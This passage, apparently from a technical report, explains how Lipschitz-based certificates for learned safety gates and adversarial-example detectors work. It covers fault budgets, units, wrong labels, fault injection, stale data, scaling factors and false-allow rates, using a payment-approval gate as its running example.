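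If the original image has a margin of 0.18, the altered image has a margin of 0.10 for its wrong answer, and the two images are 0.10 apart, then L* is about 2. An estimate of 2.3 is large enough because its ratio to L* is 1.15, while an estimate of 1.8 is too small because its ratio is 0.9. Certified coverage is the share of successful attacks that the detector refuses with a ratio of at least 1.

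On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the basic detector refused every successful attack in the test, but its certified coverage was 76.4%. Its refusals of the remaining attacks were correct but not proven. The ratios were above 1 or close to it, which explains why the detector refused so many more attacks than it could certify. It also refused 29.5% of unaltered images.

A stronger version of the detector makes several searches for each image and keeps the largest slope. It raised certified coverage by 14.5 to 34.8 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 settings. Even the smallest gain would raise coverage from 76.4% to about 91%. The time per image rose from 0.071 to 0.183 seconds. Because a larger estimate makes the filter stricter, the share of unaltered images it refused also rose, by up to 7.3 points across the datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the basic detector's coverage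 at the same ε was only 20.4% for one standard network, and the stronger version raised coverage by up to 66.3 points, depending on the setting.

Extra searching therefore increases coverage considerably, but the result is weaker than a certificate. Computing L* requires the original image, which the researchers have in a test but a deployed detector doesn't, so the detector can't determine whether a given image is covered. The coverage figure is also specific to the attacks the researchers ran. When they designed an attack to produce wrong answers with large margins, up to 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet got past the basic detector. A payment gate with an estimated constant couldn't determine whether a given record is covered either, because it doesn't have access to the true record. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor makes it less likely to be too small but doesn't make it a guaranteed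 bound.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Even a correct proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The orthogonal matrix in the Cayley example has entries of 0.6 and 0.8, which binary can't represent exactly. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, both stored values are slightly too large, so the layer's norm is about 1.000000024 instead of 1. The program also rounds when it adds up the score and compares it with Lε. For a small gate, the designer can bound these errors and add an allowance to the threshold. The allowance has to grow with the number of operations and the coarseness of the arithmetic, and some 16-bit formats keep only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, a 2026 image network that uses reduced precision to make training more efficient. Its constant is valid only if the arithmetic is accurate enough throughout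 the process, not just in the final certification step.

Ordinary programming mistakes can do far more damage than rounding. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found errors in the published code for GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying networks with a global Lipschitz bound. These errors could make its certificates false. In one demonstration, the code certified a model's answers on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but changes within that radius could alter the answer for an even larger share of the digits.

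Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code must guarantee and a tool checks a proof that it does. Users no longer have to trust that the programmer translated the theorem into code correctly, but they still have to check that the deployed network uses the same weights and units as the certified one.

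## Which input faults does the bound cover, and in what units?

The Lipschitz test measures an input error as a distance, which depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a record contains a risk rating r between 0 and 1 and a payment amount a in dollars, and the score is 0.60 − r − 0.0001a. With ε = 0.10, the certificate covers an error of up to 0.10 in the rating but only up to ten cents in the amount. If a programmer stores the amount in thousands of dollars instead and keeps the same ε, the certificate covers an error of up to $100 in the amount.

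| Unit for the amount | Slope per unit | L | Score needed at ε = 0.10 | Largest covered error in the amount alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.100 | $0.10 |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.1005 | $100 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1.414 | 0.141 | $1,000 |

A given record has the same score in all three rows, but the certificate covers different errors. On a plot of rating against dollars, the covered errors fill an ellipse that extends 0.10 in the rating and anywhere from ten cents to $1,000 in the amount. In general, if the program multiplies field i by sᵢ before measuring distance, the certificate covers every error δ with Σ(sᵢδᵢ)² ≤ ε², which allows up to ε/sᵢ in field i alone. Choosing a field's unit therefore sets how much error the certificate tolerates in that field. (Scaling the inputs inside the network to help training is a separate step, which leaves the budget alone if the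 certified constant grows by the same factor.)

Delattre and colleagues put all numeric fields on a common scale before training and certification. They map bounded quantities, such as risk scores, linearly to between 0 and 1. For quantities with a few very large values, such as payment amounts and response times, they take the logarithm before rescaling.

The two treatments give ε different meanings. On the server-monitoring data, 0.10 is 10 percentage points of processor load, whether the server is idle or busy. On a logarithmic scale, 0.10 is a ratio. If the scale runs from $1 to $10,000, a step of 0.10 multiplies the amount by about 2.5, so a recorded $40 might really be $100, and a recorded $4,000 might really be $10,000. The logarithmic scale therefore suits errors proportional to the amount, such as an outdated exchange rate, better than errors of a fixed size, such as a missing $5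 fee.

The radius limits the combined error across all fields. With nine numeric fields, a Euclidean radius of 0.10 covers an error of 0.10 in one field or 0.033 in each of the nine at once.

### Ball, box or ellipsoid?

A designer can replace the single radius with a separate budget for each field. Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, state the general rule for Lipschitz certificates: to cover errors measured in one norm, bound the score's gradient in the dual norm. For a linear score with weights wᵢ, the largest possible fall in the score is

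- ε√(Σwᵢ²) for a ball of radius ε,
- Σeᵢ|wᵢ| for a box that allows an error of eᵢ in each field,
- √(Σ(aᵢwᵢ)²) for an ellipsoid that extends aᵢ along each field.

Suppose two fields have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.03, and each shape is sized to cover 95% of the errors. The ball then has a radius of 0.060. The box extends 0.022 in the accurate field and 0.067 in the noisy one, and the ellipse extends 0.024 and 0.073. If the policy limits 0.8 times the accurate field plus 0.6 times the noisy one, the gate must stay 0.060 below the limit with the ball, 0.058 with the box and 0.048 with the ellipse. The ball and the box require larger margins because the ball includes large errors in the accurate field, which almost never happen, and the box includes corners where both errors are at their largest at once.

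The ball sometimes works better than the ellipse. For a policy that depends only on the noisy field, the three distances are 0.060, 0.067 and 0.073, so the ball leads to the fewest refused records.

Delattre and colleagues ran this comparison on a policy with six numeric fields. They sized each shape on one part of the data and checked on another that it covered about 95% of the injected faults. They report robust-safe allow rates of 0.45 for the ball, 0.48 for the box and 0.62 for the ellipsoid. The test was exact, so it would allow every record that is safe throughout its own budget. Since the reported rates are below 1, their denominator must be a wider set, and they are most useful for comparing the shapes. With each shape, about 3.8% of the decisions counted were false allows, all caused by faults beyond the budget, so the ellipsoid's higher allow rate did not come from accepting more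 risk.

The ordinary Lipschitz test works for a learned gate when the input errors lie in an ellipsoid, because dividing each field by its own error budget turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1. The designer only has to choose the units before training so that typical errors are about the same size in every field. In the card-transaction data, error sizes still differed after normalization, with a 95th-percentile error of 0.055 in one field and 0.019 in another.

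All three shapes are symmetric, so they treat a rating that is too high like one that is too low. Petrov and colleagues use the direction of the gradient as well as its length, and prove that this never shrinks the certified region. For the gate 0.60 − x and a received rating of 0.46, the ordinary certificate covers true ratings between 0.32 and 0.60. Using direction extends it to every rating below 0.60, because a lower rating only raises the score. This doesn't change the decision if errors can go either way, but if faults can only overstate the rating, the gate needs no reserve.

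### Wrong labels have to be listed

No choice of units makes a wrong label a usefully small change in the input. Neural networks usually receive a label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that label. Replacing one label with another moves this list by √2, or about 1.41, which is 14 times an ε of 0.10. A gate with L = 1 would need a score above 1.41 to withstand one wrong label. The score 0.60 − x never exceeds 0.60, so the gate would refuse every payment.

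The gate therefore has to list and test every permitted combination of labels instead. The list gets longer as d, the number of fields that may be wrong, increases. Suppose a record has three categorical fields with 3, 3 and 4 possible labels. With d = 1, the list has 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8 entries, including the received record. With d = 2 it has 8 + 16 = 24 entries, and with d = 3 it has 24 + 12 = 36. Delattre and colleagues report these same counts for one of their policy sets, and 18, 109 and 256 for a synthetic set with more labels.

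A longer list takes more computation and leads to more refusals. On a finance policy, the learned gate's robust-safe allow rate fell from 59% at d = 1 to 51% at d = 2 and 45% at d = 3. The rate falls further with randomized smoothing, because it has to divide its permitted chance of error among all the combinations. In another experiment, listing one unneeded alternative reduced the allow rate from 17.2% to 10.9%, and listing eight reduced it to 0.2%. The list should therefore contain only the labels that known faults can produce.

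Some models don't need the full list. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first joint certificates for numeric and categorical fields. Their models add up the outputs of very small decision trees that each use one field, so each wrong label changes the total independently of the others. If a wrong source could lower the total by 0.08, a wrong region by 0.05 and a wrong currency by 0.02, the largest possible drop for d = 2 is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. This shortcut fails for a network or policy in which the effect of one label depends on another.

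### Why two separate certificates don't combine

The first payment example would pass one check for numeric errors and another for wrong labels, but would be unsafe if both errors occurred. Delattre and colleagues prove the general result and work out which ratings it affects. Suppose the limit is 0.60 for a credit check and 0.52 for a sanctions screen. The budget is ε = 0.10 and d = 1, and the gate receives a rating of 0.46 from a credit check.

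| Errors considered | Worst true record | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.56, credit check | 0.60 | passes |
| Label only | 0.46, sanctions screen | 0.52 | passes |
| Both | 0.56, sanctions screen | 0.52 | fails |

For the general proof, let q be the limit under the received label and q − Δ the limit under the other label. The numeric check passes when the rating x ≤ q − ε, and the label check passes when x ≤ q − Δ. The two errors together can make the action unsafe when x > q − Δ − ε. Both checks therefore pass an action that can be unsafe when x is above q − Δ − ε and no higher than the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. This interval has length min(Δ, ε), so it exists whenever Δ and ε are both positive. In the example it runs from 0.42 to 0.50. Both checks are already exact, so improving either one wouldn't remove the interval.

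Adding the two effects and comparing their sum with the margin works. The label can reduce the margin by 0.08 and the number by 0.10, so the gate requires a margin of 0.18 and allows ratings only up to 0.42. The sum is easy to compute here because the label lowers the limit by the same amount at every rating. When the label's effect varies with the numbers, certifying the numbers under each possible label accounts for the variation.

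Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that randomized smoothing has the same difficulty. They derive a joint certificate and test it on census records with standardized numeric fields. It certified over 30% of the records at a radius of 1.9 when all labels were correct, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 when two wrong labels were permitted.

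The size of the gap in practice depends on the policy. In the card-transaction data, with ε fixed at 0.10, Delattre and colleagues found that 1.1% of records passed both separate checks but failed the joint one at Δ = 0.02, and 3.3% did at Δ = 0.08. The share levelled off at 4.0% once Δ exceeded ε, as the formula predicts. They had written the card-transaction policy themselves, so they also tested French social-housing rules, whose income ceilings vary by zone. Of 20,000 generated cases, 1,773 fell in the gap. A gate that checked only the received record granted all of them, and the exact joint test granted none.

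A housing zone describes where a home is, but the faults of interest affect labels that software attaches to data. The researchers searched public registries of agent tools for rules whose limits depend on such labels. They found 31 candidates but could not document such a rule for any of them. The gap exists, but nobody yet knows how often real agents encounter it.

### Measuring a budget by injecting faults

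A certificate covers errors up to a stated size, but people usually identify faults by their cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, following the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. A fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a discrepancy between a value and the correct one, and a failure is the loss of intended behavior that may follow. At the payment gate, a stale cache is a fault and the wrong rating it supplies is an error. To set ε and d, someone has to measure how large an error each fault produces.

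The usual method is fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults in a system to see what happens. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) lists simple versions for hardware, such as fixing a bit at 0 or flipping it. For records, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take a record known to be correct and run it through the program that assembles records while causing one fault, such as a read from an old cache entry.
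2. Count the wrong labels in the output and measure the numeric error in normalized units.
3. Repeat this many times, take the 95th percentile of the numeric errors, and declare an ε at least that large.
4. Check on data not used so far that about 95% of the errors still fall within ε.

Delattre and colleagues collected 4,000 samples for each fault. These are their results before any validation of the records:

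| Injected fault | Wrong labels | Share with numeric error within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source, wrong policy version, or environment label changed between reading and acting | 1 | 100% (numbers unchanged) |
| Random noise in the numbers | 0 | 99.8% |
| Inconsistent normalization | 0 | 97.4% |
| Stale cache | 0 | about 64% |
| Schema error (values placed in the wrong fields) | 0 | about 13–18% |
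| Key collision (lookup returns another entity's data) | 0 | about 0–1% |

They then checked each record's integrity and freshness. For the faults the budget is meant to cover, the 95th percentile of the remaining numeric error was between 0.079 and 0.095, just under the declared 0.10. Without the freshness check, 0.10 would cover only about two thirds of the stale reads.

The researchers repeated the calibration with Marble, an open-source engine for detecting fraud and money laundering. Calibrating on half of the data gave an ε of 0.052. On 800 transactions from the other half, only 0.6% of the covered faults both exceeded the budget and changed the engine's decision. The share was 20.7% for schema errors and key collisions.

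These tests support the procedure more than the particular value of ε. The team chose which faults to inject and in what proportions, and the pooled 95th percentile depends on that mix. A company whose records are often stale would need a larger ε, or a stricter freshness check, than one whose main problem is rounding.

Fault injection also doesn't automatically give an ε. Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 routines that inject faults into camera, LiDAR and radar data at four severity levels, but those levels are not distances. A small physical fault can produce a large Euclidean error. For instance, a slightly misaligned camera shifts every edge in the picture. Faults in short records of normalized numbers are much easier to describe with a radius.

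### Errors outside the budget

Schema errors and key collisions escape the bound because they change the numbers drastically without changing any label. If a program puts a customer's age score in the field for the risk rating, the record still looks valid, and the gate certifies a number unrelated to risk. The 95th-percentile error for key collisions was about 1.2, twelve times the declared budget, so enlarging ε to cover such errors would make the gate refuse nearly everything. Checks on the record's format and identity have to catch these faults before the record reaches the gate.

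Deliberately false records cause a similar problem. When Delattre and colleagues had a source report fabricated values 0.40 away from the truth, the gate allowed 28% of the records. At a distance of about 0.7, it allowed all of them.

The exact test also has no safety margin just past its limit. The researchers fixed the certificate at ε = 0.10 and d = 1, then chose the worst errors slightly outside those bounds. An error of 0.11 made 4.6% of certified allows unsafe in the finance setting and 8.3% in the server-monitoring setting. Keeping the numeric error at 0.10 but corrupting two labels raised the shares to 12.6% and 29.7%. A budget of d = 1 therefore relies on faults occurring one at a time. The researchers recommend d = 2 where an attacker could cause several at once.

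### How old can a record be?

A stale record's age is measured in seconds, so it must also be converted to the units of ε. If a rating changes by at most 0.01 per second, a record ten seconds old can be wrong by up to 0.10. If the rating changes at most half as fast, the record can be twice as old for the same maximum error.

Delattre and colleagues measured this conversion by comparing successive records for the same payment card. The 95th percentile of the numeric error passed 0.10 after about 10 seconds. Few cards had records that close together, so the estimate is rough, but the error was clearly over the budget by one minute:

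| Age limit for records | 95th-percentile error | System false allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.174 | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.292 | 5.8% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

System false allows include those caused by errors larger than ε. The false-allow rate within the budget was zero at every age, so a company that monitored only that rate would miss the whole increase. Even the 1.8% is uncertain, because a finer analysis in the same preprint found 3–5% for ages between 30 and 90 seconds. No age limit under a minute that had enough data kept system false allows below 1%. The researchers conclude that the system should recompute the rating when it makes the decision.

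An age limit is also hard to set because the same delay can be harmless at one time and dangerous at another. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), researchers delayed the signal from an accelerator-pedal sensor in a simulated car. The controller kept the engine stable for the first 120 seconds, but the delay caused unacceptable engine speeds between 175 and 375 seconds. A limit based on the stable period would have allowed too much delay later in the drive.

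The driving tests in *FaultGene* (2026) treat sensor data that arrives too late as missing, so the system never uses it to estimate current conditions. A payment gate can do the same by refusing any record older than a set limit, provided that whoever sets the limit measures the error when ratings change fastest.

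## What does a scaling factor change?

After setting ε from measured faults, a designer can still multiply the network's inputs, its output score or the Lipschitz constant by some factor. Each of these could be called a scaling factor, but some leave the proof intact at any value, while others change the size of the error that the proof covers. In the table, L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network h, and L̂ is an estimate that may be too small.

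| What the designer multiplies | Test | Error the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| The numeric inputs, by f, raising the constant to fL | h(fx) > fLε | ε |
| The finished score and its constant, both by c | c·h(x) > cLε | ε |
| The constant alone, by κ | h(x) > κLε | κε |
| An estimate of the constant, by a safety factor γ | h(x) > γL̂ε | (γL̂/L)·ε, with L unknown |

### Scaling that the constant absorbs

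Suppose a program multiplies the numeric inputs by f before they reach the network. Two records a distance r apart are then fr apart at the network, so their scores differ by at most fLr. The whole gate therefore has Lipschitz constant fL, and the two-line proof works with fL in place of L. This holds for every f, however well the network has learned the policy.

With a limit of 0.60 and f = 4, the network receives 4x and subtracts it from 2.4, so the score is 2.4 − 4x. For ε = 0.10, the required score is 0.40, so the gate allows ratings below 0.50, as the gate 0.60 − x did. If the designer forgets to raise the required score from 0.10 to 0.40, the gate allows ratings below 0.575, and the proof covers errors only up to 0.025.

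Multiplying a finished network's output by a constant doesn't change the certificate either. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows this for temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier's confidence after training by dividing every score by a number T, the temperature. This divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by T, so the certified radius, which is their ratio up to a fixed factor of √2, stays the same.

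### Why f still matters during training

Since f drops out of the proof, any benefit has to come from training. To see how, let h be any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and define k(x) = h(fx)/f. Scaling the input multiplies the slope by f, and dividing the output by f undoes this, so k also has a constant of at most 1, and h(fx) = f·k(x). Conversely, any such k comes from the function h(u) = f·k(u/f).

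Over all functions with a constant of at most 1, then, scaling every input by f is the same as multiplying the output by f. The test h(fx) > fε becomes f·k(x) > fε, which is just k(x) > ε. A designer who uses f = 1 and another who uses f = 6 are choosing from the same set of gates with the same certificates. (Real networks are a smaller set, but the equivalence is also exact for networks built from weights, biases and ReLU, if the biases grow by f as well.)

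Training may still select a different gate from that set, because the training loss depends on f·k(x). *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes this point for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, where changing a multiplier τ in the loss is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant. The paper calls τ a temperature, but a temperature usually divides the score and τ multiplies it, so the factor f is an inverse temperature in the usual sense.

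Designers often train a two-outcome gate by minimizing the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−f·m)), where the signed margin m is k(x) for a safe record and −k(x) for an unsafe one. Training weights each record by 1/(1 + exp(f·m)), multiplied by f, which is the same for all records and acts like a larger training step.

Raising f makes training concentrate on records near the boundary, which determine where the gate places the limit. At f = 1, a record with a margin of 0.1 has a weight of 0.475 and one with a margin of 0.6 has a weight of 0.354, so the closer record has about 1.3 times the weight of the other. At f = 6, the weights are 0.354 and 0.027, and the ratio is about 13.

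### A small factor can misplace the limit

An ordinary network can compensate for a poor choice of f by growing its weights. Béthune and colleagues prove that if such a network drives its logistic loss to zero, its Lipschitz constant must grow without bound. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can't compensate this way. Even with the limit in the right place, a record with a rating of 0 can score at most 0.60, which the logistic function converts at f = 1 to a 65% probability of being safe. The loss would still fall if that score rose, even though the record is far from the limit.

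For example, suppose ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the policy permits those up to 0.60. Given a gate's score at 0.60, the slope limit bounds how high it can score safe ratings and how low it can score unsafe ones. A straight line of slope −1 reaches both bounds, so the gate with the lowest loss has the form c − x, where x is the rating, and training only has to find c, the learned limit.

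| f | Learned limit c | Ratings allowed at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | below 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.66 | below 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.61 | below 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.60 | below 0.50 |

These are the exact minimizers of the loss for unlimited data, so better training wouldn't help. At f = 1, safe records far from the limit still have considerable weight, and there are more safe records than unsafe ones. Raising the whole line therefore lowers the total loss, even though it puts the limit far too high. Every certificate in the table is valid for its gate because the slope is exactly 1, but every rating above 0.50 that a gate allows is a false allow.

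A small factor can also cause needless refusals. If the policy's limit is 0.40, most records are unsafe, and f = 1 gives a learned limit of 0.09, so the certified gate refuses everything. Whether a small factor produces false allows or needless refusals depends on the mix of records in the training data, so it isn't a cautious choice.

Béthune and colleagues analyze the limit as f approaches zero, where the loss becomes a constant minus a multiple of the average signed margin. Every record then has the same weight, wherever it lies. They prove that the resulting classifier can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, even when the two classes don't overlap. They also trained networks on classes made of two clusters, one with 90% of the points and the other with 10%. With a large multiplier the network fitted both clusters, but with a small one it treated the minor cluster as noise.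 In a payment gate, the minor cluster might be a source that supplies few records.

They conclude that the default multiplier of 1 in common software is part of the reason these networks are considered inaccurate. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network whose Lipschitz constant was 1. They also trained a constrained network to reproduce randomly assigned labels for the CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy, so the constraint on the slope doesn't prevent a network from learning a complicated boundary.

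### A large factor can leave too little margin

The random labels also show that a large factor may lead the network to fit mistakes in its training data. Suppose a mislabeled record lies 0.3 on the wrong side of the boundary. Compared with a correctly labeled record 0.3 on the right side, it has about 1.3 times the weight at f = 1, 6 times at f = 6, and about 400 times at f = 20. When Béthune and colleagues trained on fractions of CIFAR-10 from 2% to 100%, larger multipliers required more data to close the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones.

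With a large factor, training also does little to increase margins beyond a small value. At f = 20, a record with a margin of 0.3 has a weight of 0.002, so raising its score from 0.3 to 0.4 hardly affects the training loss. That increase can still determine whether the decision is certified if ε is large enough.

Chiron and colleagues measured both effects by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L, which corresponds to varying f. Certified accuracy is defined as before, for changes of up to 0.141. The last column assumes that only two classes compete and gives the logistic weight that remains at a score gap of √2 × L × 0.141, the gap needed for the certificate.

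| L in training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Weight left at the required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 0.31 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 0.04 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 0.002 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | below 10⁻¹¹ |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves both kinds of accuracy. At L = 1, the network fits the data so poorly that it has few correct answers to certify. Beyond L = 4, accuracy keeps rising but the certificates shrink, and by L = 128 they have almost disappeared. The last column suggests that this is because training at L = 128 stops widening the gap between scores long before it is wide enough for the certificate.

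A designer can counter this by subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score during training, much as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. Chiron and colleagues used an offset of 3 with a training method that adjusts L automatically. This raised certified accuracy from 34.5% to 63.1%, while plain accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%.

The same experiments show that scaling a network's scores after training has a different effect from setting its Lipschitz constant L before training. Chiron and colleagues looked for the factor that made a network's stated confidence match how often it was right. For a network already trained with L = 1, the best factor on its scores was about 1.85. When they set L before training instead, the best value was about 32. Retraining with L = 1.85 would therefore be far from the best value. The two values differ because a network learns different features under a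 different constraint.

### When only the numbers are scaled

Scaling the inputs is equivalent to scaling the loss only if every input is multiplied by the same factor. Delattre and colleagues multiply the numeric fields of their records by f and leave the categorical fields unchanged. They also multiply the certified constant by f, so their certificates remain valid, but scaling only some of the fields gives f a second effect on what the gate can learn.

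Suppose the labels enter the network as the lists of zeros and ones described earlier, and the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 over its whole input. Changing a label moves the input by √2, so it changes the score h by at most √2. Dividing h by f, as before, gives k, whose slope in the numeric fields is at most 1. Changing a label therefore changes k by at most √2/f. Scaling only the numbers is thus the same as scaling the whole input by f and then dividing the label codes by f.

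The scaling factor f restricts how strongly the gate can react to a label. In the earlier example, the limit was 0.60 for a credit check and 0.52 for a sanctions screen, so if k follows both limits at full slope, changing the label changes k by 0.08. The network allows a change of up to 1.41 at f = 1 and up to 0.24 at f = 6, both more than enough. At f = 20 it allows only 0.07, so it can no longer follow both limits at full slope. This happens at smaller factors for policies whose limits differ more between labels.

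The certificate doesn't need the cap, because the gate lists the possible labels and uses L only for numeric errors. A designer who wants a large f could enlarge the label codes too without raising the constant in the test. The network could then separate the labels without a steeper slope in the numeric fields.

Delattre and colleagues introduced the scaling because their network was underfitting, and they used held-out data to choose a factor from 2, 3, 4 and 6. They explain that with too small a factor, the network resolves the numbers too coarsely and misplaces the policy's boundary. The certified allows are then based on the misplaced boundary. The example with the learned limit of 0.91 shows one way this can happen even when the network is flexible enough.

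### A multiplier on the constant alone

A designer whose gate refuses too much might relax the test to h(x) > κLε, with κ below 1, instead of retraining the gate. If L is valid, the two-line proof then shows only that the score stays positive for errors up to κε, so scaling by κ is equivalent to changing the fault budget from ε to κε. For example, κ = 0.5 with ε = 0.10 gives the same guarantee as the original test with ε = 0.05. A κ above 1 covers larger errors but refuses more records.

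The relaxed test can still happen to be sound for the full budget. Take the flatter gate from earlier, h(x) = 0.5(0.60 − x), with its proven constant of L = 1:

| κ | Score required | Ratings allowed | Sound at ε = 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | below 0.40 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | below 0.50 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | below 0.55 | no, unsafe between 0.50 and 0.55 |

In the row for κ = 0.5, the gate makes no needless refusals. This setting is sound because the score's true slope is 0.5, so an error of 0.10 can lower the score by at most 0.05. The bound L = 1 does not imply that κ = 0.5 is sound. With the same L and κ, the better-fitted gate 0.60 − x would allow ratings below 0.55, and those between 0.50 and 0.55 would be false allows.

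So κ = 0.5 is justified only if the designer proves that the slope never exceeds 0.5, perhaps with one of the tighter bounds described earlier. The designer can then use 0.5 as the constant and drop κ.

Test data can't replace that proof. Suppose 1% of the records that a relaxed gate allows are unsafe for some error in the budget. A test set with 100 certified allows would contain no unsafe records about 37% of the time, and the relaxed gate would then look sound.

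A typical slope isn't enough either. Suppose a score equals 0.60 − x near the limit but levels off at 0.08 for lower ratings. Its slope is zero for most records, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. With that constant and ε = 0.10, the gate refuses every record because no score exceeds 0.10. The gate allows records only if κ is below 0.8, and every such κ also allows ratings between 0.50 and 0.52, which an error within the budget can take past the limit. So no multiplier makes this gate both useful and sound, even though its boundary is in the right place.

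The learned gates of Delattre and colleagues seem to have had this kind of problem. On three sets of policies (finance, server reliability and operations), the Lipschitz test allowed only about a third of the robust-safe set. A proven local bound put the slope at about 0.98, compared with the certified constant of 1. Using the smaller number would lower the required score only from 0.100 to 0.098 and recover almost none of the rest. An exact solver run on the same networks allowed the entire robust-safe set but took about 1.7 seconds per record.

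The networks had therefore learned to separate the robust-safe records from the unsafe ones, but their scores were too low for the Lipschitz test. A different f changes the scores that training produces, whereas κ only changes how the gate uses them. Brau and colleagues similarly point out that tighter constants don't automatically give large certificates, because training also has to push the boundary away from the data.

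### Safety factors on an estimate

A safety factor γ above 1 is for designers who have only an estimate, L̂, of the true constant L. Multiplying L̂ by γ restores the full guarantee if γL̂ is at least L. If γL̂ is less than L, the proof covers errors only up to (γL̂/L)·ε. The factor still helps in that case, but the designer can't calculate how much without knowing L.

For example, suppose a score has a slope of 2 for ratings between 0.50 and 0.60 and a slope of 0.5 below that. If nearly all traffic has ratings below 0.50, sampling gives L̂ = 0.5. With ε = 0.10 and no safety factor, the gate allows ratings below 0.575. A factor of 1.5 lowers this limit to about 0.563, and a factor of 3 lowers it to 0.525. It takes a factor of 4 to lower it to 0.50, where the false allows end. A designer who saw only the samples would have no reason to choose 4 over 1.5.

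The factor of 1.5 that Huang and colleagues used for a simulated vehicle was ample, but they knew this only because they had also computed a proven bound, which they could have used as the constant instead. In their experiment with a hidden steep slope, the declared constant would have needed a factor of at least 31.7, and no factor could have corrected the estimates of zero.

Zhang and colleagues raise their estimates by searching repeatedly for steep slopes. This has an advantage over a fixed factor because the estimate rises most where the searches find such slopes, but the searches can still miss some.

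Retraining the classifier can also reduce the number of unaltered images the detector refuses, which a larger estimate can only increase. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on deliberately altered images, tends to widen the margins on unaltered ones. For a standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, it cut the share of unaltered images that one detector refused from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

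## How do the size of the allowed region and the false-allow rate move together?

A designer can enlarge the allowed region by retraining with a different factor, tightening the constant or switching to another test. The false-allow rate then falls slightly if the added records are robust-safe, and rises if an error within the budget could make them unsafe. Deriving the condition that Delattre and colleagues proved for the Lipschitz test helps predict which kind of record a change will add.

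### Deriving the required distance

Let m be the distance from a received record to the nearest unsafe record under the worst labels in the budget. Let h be the gate's lowest score over those labels, L the certified constant, and S the score's actual steepest slope, which is at most L. Dividing a score by S turns it into a distance, so h/S is the gate's estimate of m. The gate underestimates m by u = m − h/S.

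1. The gate allows the record if h > Lε.
2. Dividing by S gives h/S > (L/S)ε.
3. Replacing h/S with m − u gives m > (L/S)ε + u.
4. Separating out one ε gives m > ε + ε(L/S − 1) + u.

Every sound gate must require a distance of ε, and the term for a loose constant, ε(L/S − 1), can only add to it. The underestimate u can be positive or negative. When u is negative, the gate overestimates the distance, and the required distance can fall below ε.

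A small overestimate doesn't produce false allows if the Lipschitz constant is loose enough to offset it. Suppose the policy's limit is 0.60, ε is 0.10, and training has produced h(x) = 0.5(0.63 − x), for which the designer can prove only L = 1. The gate should require a distance of 0.10 from the limit. The loose constant adds 0.10 and the misplaced boundary subtracts 0.03, so the gate requires 0.17 and allows ratings below 0.43, all of which are robust-safe. If a better proof correctly lowers the constant to 0.5, the gate allows ratings below 0.53, and those above 0.50 are false allows because the extra margin no longer offsets the misplaced boundary.

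### A boundary slightly too high

With the score 0.63 − x and L = 1, the constant is exact and every certificate is valid for the gate. The gate again allows ratings below 0.53. If ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it allows 53% of them, and 3% of all ratings are false allows. The false-allow rate is 0.03/0.53, or 5.7%. Moving the learned limit gives:

| Learned limit | Ratings allowed | Robust-safe allow rate | False-allow rate |
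|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | below 0.40 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.57 | below 0.47 | 94% | 0 |
| 0.60 | below 0.50 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.63 | below 0.53 | 100% | 5.7% |
| 0.70 | below 0.60 | 100% | 16.7% |

This table shows no trade-off between the size of the allowed region and the false-allow rate. Raising the learned limit to 0.60 adds only robust-safe records, and raising it further adds only false allows.

A trade-off appears when the boundary is too high in some places and too low in others. Suppose half of the payments are domestic and half are foreign, the limit is 0.60 for both, and no fault in the budget affects the domestic/foreign label. If the gate has learned limits of 0.63 for domestic payments and 0.50 for foreign ones, its robust-safe allow rate is 90% and its false-allow rate is 3.2%. Raising the required score from 0.10 to 0.13 removes all the false allows, but the gate then refuses more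 foreign payments, which lowers the robust-safe allow rate to 87%. Retraining that corrected both limits would improve both rates.

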